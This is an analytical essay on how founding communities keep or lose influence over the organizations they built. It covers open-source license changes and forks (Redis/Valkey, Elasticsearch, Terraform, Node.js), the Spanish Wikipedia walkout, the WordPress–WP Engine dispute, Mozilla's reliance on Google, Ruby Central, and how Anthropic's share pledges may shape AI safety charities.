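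Oracle then gave the code and the OpenOffice name to the Apache Software Foundation, an older nonprofit. The shared copyright let Oracle offer the code under Apache's permissive license, so LibreOffice could use Apache's improvements, but Apache could not use LibreOffice's. Most active developers worked on LibreOffice, but the community never got the name back, and many users kept downloading the program whose name they knew. Ten years after the fork, The Document Foundation published an open letter asking Apache to tell those users about LibreOffice.

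The Node.js fork went much better. Node.js runs JavaScript programs on servers, and Joyent, the cloud company that had employed its creator, owned the name. By 2014 new releases had nearly stopped, and contributors wanted a say in decisions. In December several of the main developers started io.js, which had its first release within weeks and frequent ones after that. Users who switched kept access to all their add-ons, because a separate company, npm, owned the registry. In February 2015 Joyent announced that it would hand Node.js to a foundation. The io.js developers voted to join in May, and the two projects released a combined version in September. The merged project kept the Node.js name and adopted the fork's way of making decisions.

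The community got Joyent to give up control of Node.js within months. Joyent depended on the people who had left, because they were most of the people who could develop Node.js. It made its money from hosting rather than from the software, so it lost fairly little by giving up control. The two sides also had no dispute over licensing and wanted the same software.

Among the companies that changed their licenses, Redis is the closest parallel to Node.js. Its owner said in 2018 that the program would always have a BSD license, but on March 20, 2024, the company switched to two licenses that restrict selling Redis as a service. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, told TechCrunch that he would not be surprised if Amazon sponsored a fork, which then happened (FOSS Force, 2024). The fork, Valkey, began eight days after the license change. It was hosted by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that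 companies fund to host shared software, and led by former Redis contributors with their employers' public support.

*Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026) counts the people who made five or more commits, or recorded code changes, to Redis and its fork, Valkey. In the year before Redis changed its license, 12 outsiders made 54% of its commits and six company employees made 28%. The employees added more lines, though a few very large changes inflate that figure. In the six months after the license change, no outsider made five or more commits. Valkey had 29 regular contributors at 10 organizations in its first six months, and 18 of them had worked on Redis. After a year it had 52 people at 13 companies.

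Elasticsearch, a search program, was different because outsiders had written very little of it. Elastic's employees wrote more than 95% of the code before and after the company changed the license in February 2021, so it lost almost no labor. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sold a hosted version and had announced a fork in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* within about a week of learning of the plan. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the previous year later worked on Amazon's fork, OpenSearch, and five of them were Amazon employees. In the fork's first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the new lines.

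Before HashiCorp changed Terraform's license in August 2023, only two regular contributors worked outside the company, and they wrote less than 1% of the new code. The new license forbids using Terraform to compete with HashiCorp, though each version becomes open source after four years. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse the change. In the first year of OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, 31 people at 11 organizations contributed regularly, and none had contributed to Terraform before. Employees of Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr wrote about 80% of the new lines of code. All three companies sell services for managing Terraform, so the license threatened their business.

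### Did the forks bring the licenses back?

Elastic and Redis returned to open source in August 2024 and May 2025, respectively, by adding the Affero General Public License (AGPL) as an option. The AGPL is a copyleft license that requires anyone who changes a program and lets others use it over a network to publish the changes. HashiCorp has apparently not done anything similar with Terraform. Foster's March 2026 timeline gives dates for the other two returns but none for Terraform. IBM, which bought HashiCorp in early 2025, also owns Red Hat, and three Red Hat employees had written code for OpenTofu.

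The timing fits the idea that companies return to open licenses when they lose people they need. Redis lost the outside contributors who had made more than half its commits, and it returned to an open license in 13 months. Elastic and HashiCorp lost almost nobody. Elastic took 43 months to return, and HashiCorp had not returned after 31. But these are only three companies, and HashiCorp got a new owner during that time.

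The companies say instead that they wanted the forks. Trollope wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (2025) that the earlier license change "achieved our goal", because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, though it had hurt relations with the community. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, wrote in the company's announcement that its change had been painful but had worked, because Amazon was fully invested in its fork. Both men had reason to present an expensive retreat as a plan. Still, Trollope did predict the fork, and the companies wanted, at least in part, to make cloud companies do their own maintenance.

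Salvatore Sanfilippo, Redis's original author, who writes online as antirez, puts more weight on the community in his account. He rejoined the company in late 2024 and found that many employees already preferred the AGPL. He also argued for it, because users had not accepted one of the 2024 licenses as open, but he declined to take credit for the decision. His account suggests that outside disapproval strengthened one side of an internal argument. This is a real form of leverage, but it is hard to measure.

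The AGPL also gives the community fewer rights than the old BSD license, which let anyone build a closed product on the code. The AGPL rules that out for companies that change the program and sell it as a service. Techzine's *Valkey, the open source Redis fork built for true community governance* explains that Redis can use Valkey's BSD code, but Valkey can't use Redis's AGPL code. Redis can therefore still benefit from the work of the contributors it drove away.

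Relicensing has not clearly helped the companies that tried it either. In a 2024 study that Foster cites, Rachel Stephens of the analyst firm RedMonk looked at several companies that had changed licenses and found no evidence that it improved their financial results. Elastic's main complaint was that customers confused Amazon's service with its own, and a trademark lawsuit addressed that more directly than relicensing did. Under a 2022 settlement, Amazon stopped using the Elasticsearch name for its services, according to The Stack's *The Big Interview*.

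Valkey has lasted longer than most forks, but estimates of its lead over Redis vary. AWS's *Valkey turns two* (2026) puts its development at nearly double the pace of Redis. *Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025), published by Percona, a company that sells support for Valkey, also calls its rate of proposed changes almost double that of Redis, but Visser's totals for 2025 are 865 and 537, a lead of about 60%. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found only a slightly higher rate of commits than at Redis in most months, and usually fewer than ten more active contributors. RedMonk's smaller estimate is probably the safer one, because Amazon, Google and Percona are its customers and any resulting bias would favor Valkey.

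### The Spanish Wikipedia walks out

Unpaid volunteers forked the Spanish Wikipedia in 2002. Wikipedia was a year old, had little more than 20,000 articles, and ran on servers belonging to Bomis, a company Jimmy Wales had co-founded. That February, Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's paid organizer, wrote that Bomis might start selling advertisements on the site within a few months, partly to pay for his job. The Spanish edition had 20 to 25 daily contributors and about 30 more who worked on it weekly. Most of the active contributors left and started the Enciclopedia Libre.

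Edgar Enyedy, who led the walkout, described it in *'Good luck with your WikiPAIDia'* (Enyedy and Tkacz, 2011). Advertising was the last of several complaints. The volunteers also wanted Wikipedia to leave its commercial web address, set up a nonprofit foundation, update the Spanish software and give them access to the server. Wikipedia's license allowed the fork, but Bomis had not kept the downloadable copy of the database up to date, so the volunteers copied their articles one by one to a server at the University of Seville.

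The Spanish Wikipedia stalled for at least a year, but two years after the fork it was larger than the Enciclopedia Libre. By 2011 it had almost 700,000 articles, and the fork had 45,000. Enyedy said the fork was never meant to last and was "merely a form of pressure". By that standard it did well, since Wikipedia never ran advertisements. Wikipedia also moved to a .org address, and in 2003 it got a nonprofit owner, the Wikimedia Foundation.

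Wales denies that the fork caused any of this. According to The Signpost's *From the archives* (2019), he says that Sanger wanted advertisements and that he himself refused them. Sanger replied that Wales had long favored them, and in *Jimmy Wales on advertisement* (Sanger, 2011) called Wales's version a lie. But Sanger agreed that the fork may have tipped the decision against advertising, even though the Spanish volunteers had wanted him out. His agreement is some evidence of the fork's influence because it credits people who had attacked him, although it also takes credit away from Wales. By Enyedy's account, Wales publicly promised to run no advertisements only after the volunteers had left, which also suggests that the fork influenced the decision.

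Wikipedia in 2002 was far from commercial independence. It had no product to sell and no staff who could write an encyclopedia in Spanish, and Enyedy thought Wales feared that other language editions would follow. A few dozen volunteers had leverage because they did nearly all the work. If they had left ten years later, when new editors were arriving every day, their departure would have had little effect.

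### Foundations as neutral owners

A community is less likely to need a fork if no company owns what the fork would leave behind. O'Mahony interviewed 75 people between 2000 and 2001 and studied how six projects, including Linux, Debian and the Apache web server, protected their work. Contributors gave away the code but kept many rights. All six projects registered trademarks. Five set up nonprofit foundations, and five assigned their trademarks to a nonprofit. Putting copyrights in a foundation was more controversial, and no project required it of contributors.

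The trademarks had practical uses. When a firm sold faulty discs of Debian's software, users complained to Debian, which then allowed the name "official Debian" only on copies made from its own master discs. Linux was the exception because its founder held the trademark personally. One informant said this was because he was the only one people trusted. That arrangement works only while people trust the founder, who can't transfer that trust by contract.

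A foundation also decides who gets a say. Debian's contributors had no formal representation until 1997, when the project began a change that ended in annual elections, according to *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025). Few communities have such direct power over their leaders. The Linux Foundation puts companies on equal terms, which protects them all from a change of license, but companies provide most of its money. A nonprofit owner can fall out with the volunteers who do its work. This happened in 2025 at Ruby Central, which runs the package registry for the Ruby programming language.

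### WordPress: the server and the name

WordPress, the software behind roughly two-fifths of the world's websites, uses the GPL, about the strongest license available. Because of that license and the thousands of people who have contributed code, nobody could realistically close the code. But control lies outside the code. Matt Mullenweg, the co-founder of WordPress, runs Automattic, the largest company in the WordPress business. He also personally owns WordPress.org, the site from which WordPress installations get updates and plugins (add-ons). The nonprofit WordPress Foundation is supposed to hold the trademark, but Automattic has the commercial rights to it.

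In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly attacked WP Engine, a hosting company that earns its money from WordPress and, in his view, gave too little back. Automattic demanded 8% of WP Engine's revenue for use of the trademark, payable in money or staff time. When WP Engine refused, Mullenweg blocked it from WordPress.org. WP Engine's customers still had the right to run WordPress, but they could no longer easily install or update plugins, as Tech.co's *Judge Tells WordPress to Quit Interfering With WP Engine* reported. WP Engine built a substitute server within about a week.

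In October Mullenweg took over the WordPress.org page of a popular plugin that WP Engine maintained, renamed the plugin and called it a fork. The license allowed him to copy the code. But an ordinary fork starts with no users, and this one kept the original's place in the directory, so sites that updated through WordPress.org received the new version automatically.

In December 2024 a federal judge in California, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, ordered Automattic and Mullenweg to restore WP Engine's access and return the plugin page. TechRadar's *Court orders WordPress parent company to stop blocking WP Engine access* reported that Mullenweg shared a post complaining that the court was "forcing an open source maintainer into providing services to a user". The objection is reasonable, because an open license doesn't oblige anyone to run a free server. But WordPress sites relied on this one by default,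 and its owner was using it against a competitor.

The dispute continues, and the judge has let WP Engine's defamation and fraud claims go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *WordPress Must Face Defamation, Fraud Claims in Trademark Suit*, 2025). In a February 2026 complaint, WP Engine says that Automattic's internal documents list at least ten other companies it could ask for similar fees (webhosting.today, *WP Engine claims Automattic planned royalty fees*, 2026). WP Engine also alleges that Automattic never transferred the trademark to the nonprofit WordPress Foundation in 2010 (Sprogis, *WP Engine Says Automattic Never Transferred the WordPress Trademark to Its Nonprofit*). These are one party's accusations, but the Foundation filed counterclaims alongside Automattic, according to WP Engine's *Ensuring Stability and Security*, so it has hardly been a neutral owner in this case.

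Unlike WP Engine, the volunteers who objected to Mullenweg's conduct could not afford a long lawsuit. In January 2025 he closed the WordPress.org accounts of several prominent critics and wished them well with a fork. They could easily have copied the code, but a fork would have had no name, no plugin directory and almost no users. That June a group of developers, recognizing that Mullenweg's power came from the server, instead started FAIR, a Linux Foundation project that offers another way to distribute plugins.

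### Whose leverage is it?

By 2024, most of Redis's regular outside contributors worked for large companies, including Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. They had done a lot for the project and many clearly cared about it, but they could move to Valkey together because their employers kept paying them. The new license also affected those employers first, because cloud providers that sold Redis as a service now needed a commercial agreement, while companies that ran it for their own use could continue much as before.

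So Valkey gave leverage mainly to the cloud companies, and other users benefited because their interests happened to match the companies' interests. Anyone can use Valkey under the old BSD license, and because it belongs to a foundation, no single company can easily change the license as Redis did. AWS reports that its customers have moved hundreds of thousands of clusters, or groups of linked servers, to Valkey. A fork can spread this quickly when a big cloud provider sells it, but volunteers could not have arranged such a move.

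OpenSearch depends on Amazon more than Valkey does. In Valkey's first six months, Amazon's staff made about a third of the commits by regular contributors, so the project could probably survive if Amazon left. RedMonk counted 30 Amazon contributors to Valkey in 2026 and at least three each from Aiven, Alibaba, ByteDance and Google. Amazon owned OpenSearch until September 2024, when it transferred the project to the Linux Foundation, 18 days after Elastic returned to open source. In the year before the transfer, regular contributors at Amazon wrote 63% of the new lines.

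Emerson expected the weaker side of a relationship to look for allies, and an ally as large as Amazon can supply everything a fork lacks except the original name. But Amazon joins for its own reasons and can leave once it has what it needs. MongoDB, a database company, began the recent wave of license changes in 2018, and no fork followed. A few months later, Amazon released its own database that worked with programs written for MongoDB, so it had no need to maintain a copy. MongoDB's users had the same legal right to fork as Redis's users, but nobody with enough programmers wanted to do it.

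## What happens to influence when the company becomes the source of money?

OpenSearch depends on programmers paid by Amazon, so Amazon largely decides how much work gets done. A founding community can come to depend on its organization in the same way. At first the organization needs the community's donations and unpaid work. Once it earns well, it can employ the community's members, sponsor their projects and fund their charities. By Emerson's reasoning, the community's influence should then shrink, and the organization may gain influence over the community.

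### Mozilla and its largest customer

Many open-source programmers have depended on Mozilla, which itself depends on Google. The project began in 1998, when the browser company Netscape published its code and outsiders joined its employees in developing it. AOL, which owned Netscape, gave $2 million to start the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation in 2003. The next year about 10,000 supporters paid for a two-page advertisement in The New York Times to announce its Firefox browser. Since 2005 the foundation has owned a company, Mozilla Corporation, which develops the browser and has no outside investors.

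Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine. Mozilla's revenue in 2023 was $653 million, including about $495 million in royalties, mostly from search. In May 2025 its finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, told a US court that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that Google paid about 85% of that, or roughly three-quarters of the total.

In 2014, Mozilla switched its default search engine in the United States from Google to Yahoo under a five-year contract reportedly worth $375 million a year, but it left the contract early and returned to Google in 2017. Muhlheim testified that Microsoft would probably pay less for the same position if Google could not bid against it.

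A court had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through payments like these, and the Justice Department wanted to ban such payments. Mozilla, which had campaigned for an open web for two decades, opposed the ban, arguing that small browsers would lose their income and that Google's own browser, Chrome, would gain. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta let the payments continue but prohibited exclusive contracts, accepting that a ban could do "crippling" harm to some companies that relied on the money. In December he limited default contracts to one year, which lets Mozilla invite rival bids more often but also gives Google more chances to reconsider the price.

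Critics see Google's influence in how slowly Firefox has restricted tracking and ads. In 2013 Mozilla planned to block most third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, but shelved the plan after advertisers protested. Firefox did not block known tracking cookies for all users by default until 2019, and it still has no full built-in ad blocker. No public document shows that Google asked for any of this. Mozilla's defenders note that Firefox kept supporting the strongest ad-blocking extensions when Google removed them from Chrome, and that Mozilla publicly opposed a 2023 Google proposal that would have let websites vet visitors' browsers. The antitrust case is better evidence of influence, because Mozilla gave the lost income as a reason for its position.

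The programmers who relied on Mozilla had less say than Google did. Mozilla paid for much of the early work on the Rust programming language and Servo, an experimental browser engine. In August 2020 it laid off about 250 people, a quarter of its staff, including the Servo team and several Rust developers. Rust's contributors found other backers, and a new foundation with five corporate founders took over the project's trademarks in 2021. In November 2024 the Mozilla Foundation cut 30% of its own staff and closed its advocacy division, the part closest to the original cause.

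### Ruby Central and its sponsors

Ruby Central is a small nonprofit that runs conferences for Ruby programmers and the server from which they download shared code. Volunteers and part-time contractors maintained the software behind the server, RubyGems and Bundler, some of them for more than a decade. In 2025 Mike Perham, who sells a widely used Ruby tool called Sidekiq, withdrew sponsorship worth $250,000 a year because he objected to Ruby Central giving a conference platform to David Heinemeier Hansson. Hansson created the Ruby on Rails framework, and his political writing had angered many programmers. Ruby Central then depended more on its other sponsors, especially the online shopping company Shopify, where Hansson is a director.

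That September, Ruby Central took control of the RubyGems and Bundler code repositories and removed the longtime maintainers' access. Ellen Dash, one of the maintainers, resigned and called it a hostile takeover. Ruby Central called it a security measure, since anyone who tampered with RubyGems could infect software worldwide, and said only people under contract should have administrative access.

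The Ruby developer Joel Drapper reported that Shopify had demanded the takeover and threatened to stop its funding. Freedom Dumlao, a member of Ruby Central's board, confirmed part of this, writing that the board had faced a deadline to put controls in place or lose the money that kept the service running. The public record doesn't settle whether Shopify asked for the maintainers to be expelled or only for better security, which a sponsor can reasonably request.

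Perham's exit probably made the remaining sponsors more powerful, and Ruby Central lost a sponsor who cared about the community's complaints. In October 2025 Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that his core team would take over the repositories, while Ruby Central would keep running the server. Some of the former maintainers started a rival server, gem.coop. They got the code away from Ruby Central but did not regain their old positions.

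### How Anthropic's shares reach charity

Effective altruists and AI safety donors used to fund AI laboratories. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in both communities, made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and several donors from these communities later invested in Anthropic. By 2026, many of the communities' charities were waiting for money from Anthropic's shares, which could reach them in three ways.

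Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The company's stock market filing described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so no charity could enforce them. The founders would also keep their influence, because a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help cast the founders' joint majority of ordinary shareholder votes (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

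About half the staff have pledged shares too, and the company matches their pledges with more shares. An employee on the older terms who pledges 1,000 shares gets a match of 3,000, so charities should receive 4,000. Newer employees get a one-to-one match. The matching shares come partly at the expense of other shareholders. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg described a large non-cash expense for the match in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors.

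Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund in 2026, and its board may add more if the company's value rises far enough. The fund is a subsidiary, so Anthropic decides who gets the money and when. The foundation that Northern Rock set up when it became a bank was at least a separate charity.

Estimates of the total depend almost entirely on the share price. The earliest figure here comes from *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026 by Transformer, a news site that discloses funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

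| Date | Price assumed | What the estimate covers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Company worth $380 billion | Founders' pledges | $37.8 billion (Transformer) |
| October 26 | Last private price, about $59 a share | Founders' pledges | $79 billion (Sataua) |
| November 18 | $83, the offer price | Founders' pledges | $112 billion (Canelakes) |
| November 19 | $95 | Fund, staff pledges and match | $156 billion (TechCrunch) |
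| November 23 | $87.64 | Fund, staff pledges and match | $144 billion (Canelakes) |

The value of the founders' pledges tripled in eight months, though none of them had promised a larger share. TechCrunch's figure includes $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching shares. That ratio implies about two-thirds of the pledged shares belong to employees on the older matching terms, who joined when the company's ties to effective altruism were closest.

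### What has changed since the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion. Charities can now plan around a public share price, but they have received very little of the money. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until late that year. Many employees will put their shares in donor-advised funds, accounts that hold gifts to charity until the donor recommends where to send them. These funds don't have to pay out a set amount each year, so the money could stay there for years.

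The company's own cash gifts have mostly gone elsewhere. Anthropic promised $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, starting with a food bank, a homeless shelter and a firefighters' toy program. It also gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In June it announced a $150 million fellowship that places coaches in charities to teach them to use AI. Gamboa (2026) reported on the fellowship in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* and quoted a critic who warned that "the fox can’t guard the henhouse".

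Charities have started to act on the money they expect. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities in poor countries, to $1 billion. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) described this as part of the preparation for new donors. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued in late 2025 that donors should give sooner. If a charity expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year, an extra $100,000 adds 10% to its budget now but only 1% next year.

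### Will charities stop criticizing Anthropic?

Some of the charities that hope for this money also check on AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviews and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Gifts from employees are not a stake in Anthropic, but a reviewer who depends on them would still have a reason to be lenient. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, acknowledged this, writing that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

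The field could also become friendlier to Anthropic without anyone holding back criticism. Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models and a group that campaigns to stop their development each have $5 million a year. Anthropic's employees then give $18 million to the testers, because they value the testers' work, and $2 million to the campaigners. The testers now have $23 million and the campaigners $7 million. Both groups say what they said before, but the campaigners' share of the money has fallen from 50% to 23%.

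That example is invented, and nobody has shown that this has happened. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests." But a funder may turn down a campaign group because it disagrees with the group's aims, or because the law limits how much lobbying a private foundation can support. Some members of the community have turned the worry into testable predictions. They predict that within five years Anthropic's shares will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups calling for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest.

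So far, some groups have protected their independence and others have criticized the company loudly. METR, a nonprofit that tests models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to stay impartial. Epoch AI, which tracks the field's progress, accepts money from large AI companies. Several other organizations had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees. A group that tests unreleased models still depends on the company even if it refuses the money, because it needs the company's permission to run the tests.

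The Center for AI Safety was one of the organizations without a published policy. On November 18, the day before trading began, it signed a public statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The center announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), at the time when the accusation could do the most damage. This is good evidence that the prospect of donations has not silenced the field. It is weaker evidence about other groups, because the center's director has also advised xAI, a competing AI company, and because outsiders would not see a nonprofit quietly drop a critical report. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic was losing allies who had helped to make it, which also doesn't suggest that money has made the community compliant.

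### Competing for the same donors

A charity loses little by approaching an Anthropic employee directly, but if hundreds of charities do it, each has to hire fundraisers to keep up, and the employees have to keep turning people down. Woo reported in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities, including some that work on neglected causes such as wild animals, were already talking to potential donors. Some fundraisers would prefer employees to give through a few expert funds, which can judge proposals better. Others object that the few dozen people who run these funds hold similar views and would decide what the whole movement does.

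Newly rich employees may need help choosing grants, because few people evaluate AI safety grants for a living. At the end of 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical team had three staff to judge more than $140 million in grants a year. If employees leave the decisions to the same few specialists, more donors will fund the same priorities.

*Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (abrahamrowe, 2026), a forum post by someone leaving a job to start a charity, describes how the community changed before most of the money had arrived. Colleagues were urging a move to San Francisco, and people were offering well-paid jobs with little clear benefit to the world. Many acquaintances spent more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. This is one person's experience, but the post received more than 400 points of approval, so many others presumably recognized it.

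Some commenters disagreed with the diagnosis. One thought people were simply reaching different conclusions about where they could do the most good. Another, Ben West, said he knew of few people whom money had led away from AI safety, and that the people usually cited as examples had never shared its concerns. A third commenter replied that thoughtful people swayed by money would still have good arguments for their choices, so West's standard of proof could miss most real cases. Emerson's idea of cost reduction, in which the weaker side comes to want what the stronger side requires, also predicts that such cases would be hard to identify.

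### Donors with their own opinions

The community's main reply to these worries is that Anthropic's employees donate as individuals, and many were members of the community before they were rich. Co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. An employee who believed in malaria nets in 2016 doesn't become the company's agent by paying for them in 2027. Employees also choose their own charities, and the company can't easily punish an employee who funds a critic.

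This is a strong reply to the claim that Anthropic will direct the money. It is a weaker reply to the example of the testers and the campaigners, which depends only on employees having similar tastes. Their tastes may differ more than outsiders expect. At least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children that effective altruists would not usually rank highly. Nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four large competitors combined, but they were a small share of Anthropic's thousands of employees.

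Independent funders also remain, but some have financial ties to Anthropic. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune, through Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and the couple moved that stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, its budget also depends on Anthropic's success. Government institutes and older foundations have no such link, but most AI safety groups have never relied on them.

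### One share price for a whole movement

The founders' pledges, the staff's pledged shares, the match and the company's fund add up to about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $3 billion. Between November 19 and 23, the estimated value excluding the founders' pledges fell by $12 billion, more than the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Charities had not yet received any of this money, so none of them lost money that week.

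The movement has lost expected funding before. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave GiveWell's charities less than it had planned because a falling stock market had shrunk its donors' fortune. That November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors. Charities lost grants they had counted on, and Effective Ventures, which housed several of the movement's main organizations, later agreed to return about $27 million. Anthropic has a real product and had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Kaufman argued that nobody would reclaim gifts of honestly earned shares even if the price collapsed.

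A fall in the share price would still hurt AI safety in particular. Stan (2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*) noted that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies' listings. A serious accident at Anthropic could therefore shrink the budgets of the people who study accidents when the public most needed their work. Donors could reduce that risk by selling their shares early and diversifying. But most employees can't sell until spring, and some who expect the price to keep rising argue for holding.

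## Can hiring from the founding community keep a mission alive?

Charities now compete for donations from Anthropic employees, some of whom came from the same communities as the charities. Before anyone expected money from these employees, people in those communities hoped that colleagues who shared their worries would make better decisions inside an AI company than outsiders could force it to make.

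Professional foresters once had a similar hope for the United States Forest Service. Its first chief, Gifford Pinchot, belonged to a small movement that wanted the government to manage forests for the long term. In 1900 his family paid for a forestry school at Yale, which trained many of the agency's early officers. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied five district rangers for *The Forest Ranger* (1960). They worked far from headquarters, among ranchers and loggers who wanted favors, yet they mostly decided as headquarters would have. Kaufman attributed this partly to how the agency selected and trained its rangers, who had absorbed its aims so well that following them felt like using their own judgment.

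A founding community can influence an organization by selecting and training people whom the organization then hires. These employees apply the community's norms to many decisions that boards and regulators never see. If managers seriously violate those norms, the employees can threaten to leave together, without anyone outside needing a vote or a lawsuit. But the employees hold this power, so the community has leverage only while they still care what it thinks.

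Shared training can also give a whole staff the same blind spot. Logging in the national forests more than tripled between the mid-1940s and the late 1960s, and the Forest Service, staffed largely by foresters, mostly saw this as good forestry. Conservationists who disagreed had more success in court than inside the agency.

Growth is the simplest way for the community to lose its hold. Suppose a company has 50 employees, 40 of them from its founding community. If one new recruit in ten comes from the community and nobody leaves, the community's share of the staff falls from 80% toward 10% as the company grows.

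| Total staff (invented figures) | From the founding community | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 400 | 75 | 19% |
| 3,000 | 335 | 11% |

The organization now employs eight times as many people from the community, but they no longer set the tone of an ordinary meeting. They may keep some leverage if they work on the same team. A hundred of them can delay a release if they make up most of the team that tests new products for danger, but not if they are spread evenly across sales, payroll and engineering.

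### Two lenders in Bolivia

Growth matters less if the organization can teach its mission to strangers. In *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two Bolivian microfinance lenders that tried to do this in opposite ways. Both made small loans to poor entrepreneurs, had to cover their own costs, and could not hire experienced loan officers. The job required judging credit like a banker and spending the day in street markets like a social worker. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes politically radical social workers who had never expected to work in a bank, and white-collar bankers surprised to be holding meetings in a crowded market.

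BancoSol opened in 1992, when a nonprofit lender that could not keep up with demand moved its loans into a regulated bank. It recruited from both social work and banking and planned to train the two groups to work together. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". Battilana and three co-authors reported in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2012 that the groups resented each other and fought so constantly that the bank could hardly operate.

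Caja Los Andes opened three years later, having seen what happened at BancoSol. It hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them itself, on the theory that people with no professional habits would more easily take on both aims. It paid loan officers according to the number and quality of their loans. Los Andes grew more slowly at first because training beginners takes time, but its approach proved easier to sustain. BancoSol later moved its own hiring and training closer to that approach.

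Battilana and Dorado concluded that a company with two aims needs a common identity to keep its staff from splitting into camps that each defend one aim. They found that hiring and training were the crucial early tools for building that identity, but that there were limits to how far these tools could reduce the tension between the two aims.

BancoSol did much of what a founding community would ask for by hiring people who already believed in the cause and putting them to work alongside the bankers. Los Andes did better with people who had no history in the cause. Its managers chose what the recruits learned, so the staff's commitment to the mission depended on the managers' commitment. A community with no part in the training can't make sure that the next class of recruits learns the same things.

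Two lenders are a small sample, and they differed in more than hiring. Los Andes could learn from BancoSol's mistakes. BancoSol lent mostly to groups who guaranteed one another's loans, while Los Andes lent to individuals. A survey of borrowers in the mid-1990s found that Los Andes's clients were somewhat better off and took larger loans. This probably reflects the customers Los Andes had always aimed at rather than mission drift. Either way, the comparison is better evidence of whether a company can hold together than of whom it helped.

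The later history doesn't clearly favor Los Andes either. BancoSol was doing badly by mid-2000, for internal and external reasons, but it recovered and by 2004 had the best rating in the Bolivian financial system. Its *Memoria Anual 2023* reported about 1.3 million small entrepreneurs as customers. Good training did not keep Los Andes from changing owners. It joined ProCredit, a German banking group, which sold it to a large Bolivian commercial bank in 2016.

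BancoSol's managers also came to see owners as part of the problem. In *History of BancoSol*, its chief executive told Triodos Investment Management, one of the bank's newer shareholders, that the mission becomes "diluted" when investors put financial return first. Triodos had a reason to publish that remark, since it presents itself as an investor that doesn't do this.

According to the 2012 article, recruits who all come from one background argue less but tend to slip back into the habits of their old jobs, which makes drift more likely. A mixture keeps both aims in view but leads to more conflict. *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) lists hiring and training as two of four things that seem to keep a company's aims in balance, along with how it sets goals and organizes its work. A company can therefore hire all the right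 people and still drift because of what it measures.

### How long the first generation lasts

Research on how early conditions persist is more hopeful for founding communities. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed in a 1965 essay, *Social Structure and Organizations*, that organizations keep features from the period when they were founded. Industries that began in the same era still had similar workforces generations later. He thought an early form might last because it still worked well, because people inside had an interest in keeping it, or because no competitor forced a change.

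*Imprinting* (2013), a review by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, defines an imprint by three features: a short period in which the organization is open to influence, traits it takes on from its surroundings during that period, and the persistence of those traits after the surroundings change. On this view, the founding community has its best chance to shape the organization early. A norm that the first thirty employees share may survive in hiring tests, meeting habits and promotion rules after all thirty have left.

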